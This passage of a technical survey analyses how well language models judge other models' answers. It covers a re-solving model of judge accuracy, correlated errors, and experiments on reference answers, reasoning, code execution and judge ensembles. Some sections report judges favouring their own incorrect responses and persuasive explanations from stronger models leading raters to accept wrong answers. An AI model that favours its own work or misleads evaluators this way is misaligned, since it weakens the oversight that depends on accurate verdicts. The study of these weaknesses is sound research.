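For free text, the formula becomes $(1+c)/2$, so a judge that can never solve the problem has an AUC of 0.50.

The assumption that mistakes are spread evenly is doubtful, since some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Chen and colleagues therefore give a more general form. Let $r$ be how often the judge's own answer matches the response when the response is wrong. Then

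$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - r}{2}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $r = 0.4$, the judge is wrong 40% of the time, always makes the same mistake as the generator when it is wrong, and has an AUC of only 0.60. If the two never made the same mistake, $r$ would be zero and the AUC would be 0.80. So if the judge solves equally well whether the response is right or wrong, its AUC lies between $c$ and $(1+c)/2$.

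Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For the judge with 60% solving accuracy, this would make $r$ about 0.24 and lower the AUC from 0.73 to 0.68. The true AUC may be even lower, because questions that the generator gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

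Agreement on wrong answers was higher between more accurate models, and between models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among judges of human preferences and found that higher accuracy does not necessarily make their errors more independent. A better solver is still a better judge in this model, because it makes fewer mistakes to share. Even if a judge that solves 90% of the questions shared every mistake with the generator, its AUC would be 0.90.

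A weaker judge can do worse than chance. If it solves 40% of four-option questions but shares all its mistakes with the generator, its AUC is 0.40. Beating random guessing is therefore not enough to make a re-solving judge useful, though it is necessary if the judge's mistakes match the generator's at least as often as chance would predict.

### Where the re-solving model fails

The model's predicted AUC can be too low for a judge that can check answers without solving the problem. Suppose a judge solves none of the free-text problems in a set, but rejects 30% of wrong answers because they have the wrong units or an impossible size, and accepts everything else. Its AUC is 0.65, although the formula gives 0.50. A written proof can also let a judge check a step without solving the whole problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, and limit their model to questions with one right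 answer where the judge has no marking guide or outside evidence.

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment falls outside those limits. Pythia-1B never produced a correct cycle, so its AUC would be about 0.50 by the formula, yet the model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly. A graph can also have several Hamiltonian cycles, so a judge that accepted only the one it found would reject other correct responses.

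A judge can also exceed the formula by recognizing a correct answer it can't recall. GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of the basketball scores. If it judged only by comparing each proposed score with the one it recalled, its AUC would be about 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 84%.

The model can also overestimate a judge because it assumes that the response does not influence the judge's own answer. A convincing wrong response may persuade the judge to agree. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) proves that a judge that commits to its own answer before seeing the response accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets those questions wrong itself. The paper also finds that judges shown a response often exceed this limit.

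Weak judges also make different mistakes from those the model predicts. A judge that re-solves free-text questions with 25% accuracy would reject three-quarters of correct responses and almost never accept a wrong one. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 instead accepted nearly everything. That benchmark supplies written steps, so it is not a fair test of the formula, but the result suggests that a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a response because it looks plausible.

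For the questions it covers, the formula still gives testers an upper limit on the AUC a judge can reach by re-solving alone, and most of the measurements by Chen and colleagues fell within it. If a judge solves 20% of a set of free-text questions, the limit is 0.60. If a tester measured 0.80, the judge might be checking the responses in some other way, or solving better once it has seen them. The AUC could also be too high because the tester pooled easy and hard questions.

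## Experiments on judges that cannot solve the problem

A judge that only re-solves the problem should fail on the same questions it gets wrong as a solver. Checking this requires measuring both how often a model solves a set of questions and how well it judges responses to them, which Tan and colleagues did for four models.

### Solving and judging the same questions

The researchers asked each model the 350 questions behind the JudgeBench pairs, then compared its answers with its record as a judge.

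| Model | Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Solving | 48.7% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| | Judging | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Solving | 61.0% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| | Judging | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Solving | 48.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 57.7% |
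| | Judging | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Solving | 33.1% | 42.9% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 40.3% |
| | Judging | 49.4% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 47.1% |

(The published table seems to have Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the wrong way round. A score of 67.9% fits 38 of the 56 mathematics questions, and 63.3% fits 62 of the 98 reasoning questions.)

Tan and colleagues conclude that judging accuracy is highly correlated with solving accuracy. The four models rank in the same order on both, but two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24.

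The overall scores also combine two opposite patterns. In coding, every model scored 14 to 38 points higher at solving than at judging. On the other 308 questions, every model scored higher at judging, by 1 point for Llama, 3 for Claude, 4 for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini. The samples are small, and GPT-4o's 16-point lead for judging in mathematics is a difference of nine questions.

Re-solving probably helps less with code because there is no short answer to compare. A judge that gets 204 for the chessboard problem only has to check which response has the same answer, but a judge that has written a correct program still has to follow the two programs it is comparing. Gemini solved 64% of the coding problems, but under JudgeBench's strict rule it judged the pairs about as well as random guessing would.

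What should GPT-4o have scored if it judged purely by re-solving? It solves 54.6% of the questions, and on those it should prefer the correct response in either order. Suppose that on the rest its own answer matches neither response, and it guesses but sticks to the same guess when the order changes. It would then be right on half of them:

$$54.6\% + \frac{45.4\%}{2} = 77.3\%$$

It actually scored 56.6%. The other three models fall short of the same calculation by 18 to 23 points.

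Shared errors could account for much of the shortfall. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so when it gets a question wrong, its answer will often match the incorrect response. It will then choose that response instead of guessing. If its errors matched at the 60% rate that Kim and colleagues found between different models, GPT-4o would guess on only 18% of the questions and score about 64%.

Inconsistency lowers the figure further. The judge works out its answer again each time it sees a pair, and Tan and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. The judge can therefore get 204 with the responses in one order and 196 with them in the other. If it had a 64% chance of being right on every question, independently in each order, it would be right in both orders only 41% of the time.

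Under these assumptions, a judge that re-solves each problem could score anywhere from about 41% to 64%, depending on how consistent it is. GPT-4o's 56.6% falls in that range, but so would the scores of many judges that work in some other way. A sharper test has to check whether the judge fails on the particular questions it cannot solve.

### Splitting the questions by whether the judge can answer them

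Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues ran such a test in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

Six models each answered all 200 questions, and people gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect", which left 1,036 for judges to assess one at a time. They also used these responses to build 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

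Five of the six models then acted as judges. Since people had already marked the models' answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference.

The researchers measured agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa:

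$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance. These are the results for pairs:

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Same: human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Same: own answer as reference | Same: human reference |
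|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with people much less on questions it had answered wrongly. Phi-4 did no better than chance on those questions. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement, so the judges could read and compare the responses well enough but lacked the right answer.

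Using a judge's own answer as the reference raised agreement for all five judges when the answer was right (from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), and lowered agreement or left it unchanged when the answer was wrong. Telling a judge to write its own answer first, as some prompts do, may have the same effects.

A judge that only solved each question again and compared answers would score no better than chance on questions it gets wrong, because its own answer would never match the correct response. GPT-4o and Llama scored above chance, at 0.30 and 0.39. They may have spotted some errors directly, and they may also have solved some of the questions on a later attempt, since the researchers classified each question by a single answer but took the majority of five verdicts in each order.

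Self-preference could explain part of the drop. The judge's own response is one of the candidates, and it is always correct in the first group of questions and always incorrect in the second. A judge that favours its own responses would therefore do well in the first group and badly in the second without re-solving anything. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models', especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. Leaving out the judge's own responses would separate the effect of self-preference from that of re-solving.

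The results for single responses show a similar drop, from 0.46 to 0.16 for GPT-4o without a reference, but they are harder to interpret because kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds has a kappa of 0.60 if half the responses are correct, but only 0.35 if a tenth are. The other models probably also give fewer correct responses to the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong. The pairs avoid this problem because each contains one correct and one incorrect response.

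A weaker judge with a good reference can outperform a stronger judge without one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. But when judging single responses, Qwen with human references scored 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the others, while GPT-4o without references scored 0.46 and 0.16.

A reference answer written by a model also helped the judges. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 when they were given no reference, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 when they were given the human reference. It fell to 0.21 when they were given a human-written reference that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit by having someone check a model's answers, which should take less time than writing answers from scratch.

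Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. All five did worse on the pairs than even the weakest judge with human references.

### How difficulty and the generator change a judge's accuracy

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so sorting problems into "answered correctly" and "answered wrongly" is crude. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models (14 open models and GPT-4o) answer each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems come from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 from college-level exams and 901 in what they call natural language reasoning. They define a problem's difficulty by how often the models solve it on average.

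Each model also judged responses from all 15 models, without reference answers. For each problem, it judged eight responses from each generator, four correct and four incorrect where possible.

As problems got harder, judges rejected more of the correct responses. Their ability to reject incorrect ones showed no clear trend. The re-solving formula predicts the fall in the true positive rate.

An example from the paper shows how this happens. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the bags then have the same contents? When Bob chooses, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags will match only if he picks one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated the answer as 1/5 and rejected a response that said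 1/3.

To find out how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written reasoning. It found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The rest had some other cause, or contained mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed. The 39.1% could also be too high, because GPT-4.1-mini had to flag any reasoning that contradicted the right answer, and a judge that rejects a correct response is likely to write such a contradiction whatever led it to reject the response.

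The generator's strength mattered most for incorrect responses. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, with one wrong response from each, so a difference in problems does not explain the fall.

They attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Stronger generators less often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or stop without an answer. In one example of such a mistake, the problem was to find the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of them picks 2. It then added the probability of that case to the probabilities of the even cases and concluded that the sum is always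 even. A reader can reject this without knowing that the answer is 13/18.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong responses, and re-solving does not easily explain this. If the judge had re-solved each problem and compared answers, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer 83% of the time, so it could have solved at most 17% of the problems. A model of that size probably solves more than that, since the only requirement for including a problem was that each model got it wrong at least once in 64 tries. It seems more likely that the judge accepted many well-written solutions that its own work would have contradicted.

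### Better solvers on hard and easy problems

Across all problems, judging performance rose roughly linearly with solving performance. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, the relationship differed between groups. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even among the best solvers. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving accuracy. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points.

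The researchers suggest that accuracy levels off on hard problems because even the best judges are not good enough solvers. Their approximate figures for mathematics cast some doubt on this when compared with the re-solving limit for free-text answers, $(1+c)/2$:

| How often the 15 models solve the problems | Judge | Solves | Limit for re-solving | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
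| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 40–50% | A weaker solver | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 90% | 75% |

The weaker solvers come close to the limit, while Qwen3-32B falls 10 to 15 points short, so it judged worse than its solving ability allowed. It may have shared more errors with the generators, or accepted plausible solutions without comparing them carefully with its own.

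On the hardest natural language reasoning questions, judges did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain this by re-solving, in which the judge solves the question itself and compares answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct response and, if wrong answers are evenly spread, half of the incorrect ones, because half differ from its own answer. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. The same calculation gives 44% with ten options and 50% with free text, which fits the researchers' observation that only natural language reasoning fell below chance.

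Some of these questions may be misleading. If 15 models average less than 30% on a three-option question, they do worse than guessing, so either most of them probably share a mistake or the reference answer is wrong. In one example, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "Uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out an animal being both. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answered "No", as most people probably would.

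### Tests of the re-solving limit

Chen and colleagues compared the limit from their re-solving formula with measured AUCs. Claude Haiku wrote the responses, and Claude Sonnet and Haiku judged them. The tasks were research mathematics with five options, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. They also tested four judges from other companies, including DeepSeek-V4-flash, a reasoning model. The limits for DeepSeek below are calculated from its published solving accuracy.

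| Judge | Task | Solves | Limit for re-solving | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Mathematics | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet | Factual questions | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku | Factual questions | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 (pooled) |
| Claude Haiku | GPQA-Diamond | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 (pooled) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Mathematics | 8% | 0.43 | 0.31 (pooled) |
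| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Factual questions | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 (pooled) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 0.82 | 0.76 (pooled) |

The first three AUCs compare only responses to the same question. The pooled AUCs also compare responses to different questions, which can raise the AUC if the judge merely gives higher scores on easy questions. On the factual questions, Sonnet's pooled AUC was 0.86, above its limit of 0.78. Comparing responses only within each question lowered it to 0.74.

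Haiku's score on GPQA-Diamond is the only one in the table above its limit. This may be because the researchers had only one response per question, so they pooled responses across questions instead of comparing responses to the same question. They also suggest that seeing a worked response may help Haiku solve the problem.

The other three judges are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of their nine pooled AUCs exceed the limit that the formula gives for their published scores, by 0.04 to 0.13. Two of the four are on factual questions, where pooling can easily add that much. The formula is therefore consistent with the measurements that compare responses to the same question, but there are only three of those.

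Solving accuracy is also hard to measure because reasoning models sometimes run out of space before giving an answer, mostly on problems they find hard. Sonnet solved 84.0% of the GPQA-Diamond questions excluding unfinished attempts, but 62.6% counting them as failures. Using the first figure would raise its limit from 0.75 to 0.89. DeepSeek-V4-flash left 75% of its mathematics attempts unfinished, so its 8% solving accuracy partly reflects how much space it had.

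Like the other judges, DeepSeek-V4-flash generally gives useful scores on problems it can solve and poor ones on problems it can't. Other evidence on reasoning models is limited. Tan and colleagues published judging scores for o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but no solving scores to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. Both accepted correct responses more often on easier problems, as the other models did, and both had more trouble with errors from stronger generators. But they also rejected incorrect responses more often as the problems got easier, which the other models did not. Longer reasoning seems to help a judge find errors mainly on problems it can solve.

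### Judging a model's own family

If a model makes the same errors when judging as when solving, it should be a poor judge of its own work. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models on nine tasks, including school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, exam questions and general knowledge. They compared how well models judged their own responses, those of other models in the same family (such as Qwen3 models of other sizes), and those of models from other families.

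Better solvers were more accurate judges overall. They accepted slightly fewer incorrect responses from other model families, but more from themselves and their own family. The researchers then measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning the text into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Judges accepted more of a generator's incorrect responses when its solutions were more similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families.

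This fits the re-solving formula, in which shared mistakes lower a judge's AUC. But the generators' strength could explain some of the result. A strong model's relatives tend to be strong too, while other families include weaker models whose errors, Zhou and colleagues found, are easier to catch. Two strong models may also write similar solutions because both are usually right. Comparing generators with equal solving accuracy would show how much family matters by itself.

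Models that check their work while solving gained least from judging it again. Lu and colleagues searched the responses for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Judging their own responses barely helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. These models had already missed any remaining errors when they first checked their work, so they would probably miss many of them again.

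The kind of task also affected how much judging improved on solving. The improvement was largest in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and smallest on questions that depend on recalling facts. It was also small for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Contrary to what Lu and colleagues say, there is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, which is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and see whether the results match. The judges evidently made little use of it.

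### What a correlation between solving and judging establishes

Models that solve more problems usually judge better, but this correlation doesn't show that they judge *by* solving. Larger and better-trained models also improve at other skills, such as reading closely and following instructions, and either could make a model a better judge even if it never worked out its own answer.

Nor does the correlation say how a judge does on problems beyond its ability. Let $c$ be the share of problems the judge solves, $a_1$ its judging accuracy on those, and $a_0$ its judging accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

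$$A = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0$$

Suppose two judges each solve 60% of a set of problems and judge pairs of responses to all of them. The first is right on 95% of the pairs from problems it can solve and 50% of the rest. The second is right on 80% of the pairs from problems it can solve and 72.5% of the rest. Both have an overall accuracy of 77%, but the first only guesses when it cannot solve the problem, while the second has some other way of telling the responses apart. Testing whether a judge can verify what it cannot solve therefore requires reporting $a_0$, its accuracy on the problems it cannot solve, separately from its overall accuracy.

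Measuring $a_0$ requires knowing which problems the judge cannot solve. If a model solves a problem half the time, a single attempt has a 50% chance of putting that problem in the "cannot solve" group, and the model may well solve it when acting as judge. More attempts make this misclassification less likely. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has only about a 4% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

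Even then, a low $a_0$ would not prove that the judge failed because it lacked the answer, since hard problems often have long, intricate solutions that are also hard to follow. The strongest evidence on this point comes from Krumdick and colleagues, because they kept the questions and responses the same and changed only the reference. GPT-4o's agreement with people on questions it had answered wrongly rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so having the right answer was enough to make it a good judge of those responses. But a judge doesn't always need the answer. Razin and colleagues' small model ranked Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly without ever producing one.

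It is also uncertain whether training a model to solve more problems will make it a better judge. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training that improves their reasoning. Average solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families became better at judging other families' responses but also accepted more of their own incorrect answers.

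## What lets a judge exceed its own solving ability

Besides training a judge to solve more problems, developers can give it more time to reason, let it run code, combine it with other judges or have the generator explain its answer. Krumdick and colleagues showed how much a correct reference answer helps, but developers seldom have one. Some forms of help also make the model a better solver, so higher judging accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the judge can verify answers to problems it can't solve.

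### Longer reasoning

Many recent models have two modes: they can reason in writing before they answer, or answer at once. This lets a tester measure the effect of reasoning while keeping the model the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. These are the results for the benchmark's reasoning part, which covers mathematics and code:

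| Judge | Verdict at once | Verdict after reasoning | Computation, compared with a verdict at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 51.5% | 70.3% | 4.3 times |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 65.8% | 86.9% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Other kinds of help improved the largest of these judges less than reasoning did. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 79.2% and needed almost nine times the computation. Combining several verdicts gave 77.8%. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 85.7%, ten points below the judge's accuracy with reasoning.

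Part of the gain came from more consistent verdicts. On a sample of RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the two responses for 76.4% of the reasoning pairs when it answered immediately, and for 96.4% when it reasoned first. If those rates hold for the full set, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from about 65% to 94%, and roughly half of the errors that reasoning removed came from verdicts that changed with the order.

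Stronger models also judge better when they reason longer, as o3-mini did on JudgeBench and gpt-oss-120b did on Hard2Verify. But longer reasoning probably also improves their solving, and by the re-solving formula that alone could improve their judging, without any new way to check a response. Separating the two effects would require measuring solving accuracy at each level of reasoning effort.

### Running the code

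Running a program gives a judge information that it could not reliably get by reading the code. But a test also needs the correct output, and working that out can be as hard as solving the problem. Some methods therefore generate only the input, run all the candidate programs on it and compare their outputs. If five programs print 7, 7, 7, 4 and 9 for one input, each of the three that printed 7 gets a vote. After many inputs, the program with the most votes is selected.

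This works only if the inputs reveal differences between the programs. Many faulty programs fail only in rare cases, which random inputs seldom hit. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for such cases. The model receives a problem and two candidate programs, can run the programs any number of times, and then writes a short program that generates an input. In the final stage of training, the reward was 1 if the input was valid and the two programs gave different outputs, 0 if they gave the same output, and −1 if the input was invalid.

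In the test of the method, Qwen3-235B wrote 64 candidate programs for each problem. The figures below are the share of problems for which the chosen program was correct.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Reward model | Generated tests with outputs (CodeRM) | Random inputs and voting | Trained search and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 74.9% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
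| OJBench | 37.1% | 34.9% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 34.4% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter reward model did worse than random choice on four of the five benchmarks. The trained search did best on all five, although the searching model is much smaller than the generator. On OJBench, the search helped pick a correct program for 48.6% of the problems, while a reasoning model of the searcher's size and family solves only 28.9% in one attempt. This is good evidence that a judge can exceed its own solving ability, but much of the gain comes from voting among the stronger generator's programs, since voting with random inputs alone reached 44.2%.

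Ma and colleagues report the largest gains on hard OJBench problems, from 9.9% to 44.0%. Their scores for easy, medium and hard problems are too high to average to the overall 48.6%, so these scores evidently cover a selected set of problems.

A revealing input shows that two programs differ, but not which of them is right. If ten of the 64 programs are correct and 20 others share a bug, the faulty group wins the vote on every input that triggers the bug, so choosing inputs that trigger it more often makes the result worse. The method also needs problems with only one right output for each input, because otherwise two correct programs can disagree.

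The same search can uncover mistakes in the labels. In one problem, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and maximise the sum of their differences. Two programs had passed all the benchmark's tests and been marked correct. But for the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned 159, which is right, and the other returned 167 because it ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when it removes them.

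### Using tools on mathematics

A judge can use code to check the calculations in a mathematical solution, even though the solution itself usually can't be run like a program. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has one model check each solution in two directions. The forward check splits the solution into small steps and tests whether each follows from the ones before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets the conditions of the problem. On the incorrect Jeff and Brad solution, the forward check should catch the division that gives 25, and the backward check should show that Brad gets nothing. The model can call Python in either check. The judge's score is the probability it gives to the verdict "True".

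The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 65,000 examples of checking. They then had several judges choose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Judge or reward model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 reward model, 8 billion parameters | 53.8% |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 70.2% |
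| Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, without the extra training | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to check in both directions | 79.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is the trained judge's lead over the Skywork model. Its lead over the same model without the extra training is 6.6 points, which better measures what the method adds. On GSM8K, the process reward model chose better than the trained judge, by 95.4% to 93.3%.

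Tools don't account for all of that gain. The judge averaged only 1.6 tool calls per solution, and a version without tools also clearly beat the untrained model. The two checks together used more than three times as many tokens as an ordinary verdict and took nearly three times as long.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the judge's criticism to the generator and let it try again. One round raised the generator's accuracy on MATH500 from about 47% to 84.2%. But a judge that solves the problem while checking can put the right answer in its criticism, and Qwen3-4B probably solves far more than 47% of these problems by itself. These results show that more thorough checking helps, but not that the judge can verify what it cannot solve.

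### Combining weak judges

A group of judges can be more accurate than its best member if the members make different mistakes. The juries that looked for flawed steps in Hard2Verify pooled the defects each juror found. Judges that give only a verdict or a score can vote instead, but a simple vote gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Weaver, a method that gives more accurate judges more weight. Weaver converts every score to "correct" or "incorrect" and estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree with one another.

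A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the responses are correct, each judge is as accurate on correct responses as on incorrect ones, and the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of responses and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. Only two sets of accuracies fit these numbers: 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. If most judges do better than chance, the first set must be right, so we can find the judges' accuracies without labeling any responses.

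Each judge's accuracy determines its weight. A judge that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 9 when it accepts, and divides them by 9 when it rejects. For the other two judges, the factors are 4 and 2.3. If the best judge accepts a response and the other two reject it, a simple majority would reject it, but the weighted odds are 9/(4 × 2.3), or about even.

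Weaver's full calculation estimates the true positive and true negative rates separately. It uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many responses are correct and to choose the cut-offs. It also drops judges that accept or reject almost everything.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 100 responses to each question, then scored them with 33 reward models and judges. The questions came from MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and two collections of exam questions.

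| Way of choosing a response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Best single reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between taking the first response and choosing perfectly, and 79% of the gap between taking the most common answer and choosing perfectly. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and judges no larger than that, it closed only 32% of the second gap, reaching 70.0% accuracy when a perfect judge would have reached 97.4%. The 97.4% is inflated, however, because three of the four question sets are multiple-choice, and 100 blind guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right one.

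The method may also need more labels than 1%. In one comparison, Weaver averaged 79.0% with standard cut-offs, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. (Another table in the same paper gives 87.5% for 1%.)

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because they increase agreement. Suppose all three judges are 70% accurate, but the second and third are copies of each other. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first judge on 58% of responses. The calculation then puts the copies' accuracy at 100% and the first judge's at 58%. Real judges are not copies, but Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra judges helped less as they added more, which they attribute to biases that judges share on hard questions.

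Weaver's judges are weak compared with a perfect judge, but some may solve problems better than the generator does. The models tested include reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. Part of the gain could therefore come from judges that can answer the questions themselves.

A model with about 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's scores, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, even though it could hardly solve graduate-level science questions itself. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. If the test questions were all new, the model had learned to judge answers it could not produce. If the test set included new responses to questions from the training data, the model could have learned which answer Weaver favoured for each question.

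### Explanations from the generator

An explanation might make a mistake easier to find, or make a wrong answer more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures which effect is stronger. A rater first judges each answer without seeing the generator's reasoning, then judges it again after reading the reasoning. The paper divides the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was right. The score is the average of the raters' second-round accuracies on the four groups, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 50%.

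In one study, seeing the generator's reasoning did not clearly help 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each student gave eight verdicts with the reasoning and eight without, so the difference is about four verdicts out of 152 and could easily be chance.

Language models seemed to benefit far more. Three small commercial models averaged 55.0% accuracy when they immediately judged the answers alone, and 84.8% when they also saw the generator's reasoning. But the researchers had chosen the 40 problems so that immediate verdicts on the answers alone would be right about half the time, which exaggerates any improvement. The models reached 85.0% when they reasoned briefly without seeing the generator's reasoning, and 90.8% when they reasoned briefly and saw it too, so the generator's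 reasoning may have added about six points.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, raters tended to score lowest when they read explanations from the most accurate models, mainly because they accepted more wrong answers. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses had a similar effect. Raters reading one 8-billion-parameter model's explanations caught 71.7% of the wrong GSM8K answers they had earlier accepted, compared with 60.2% after the model had this training. More persuasive writing may not explain the whole drop, because the wrong answers that remain after training may come from harder problems.

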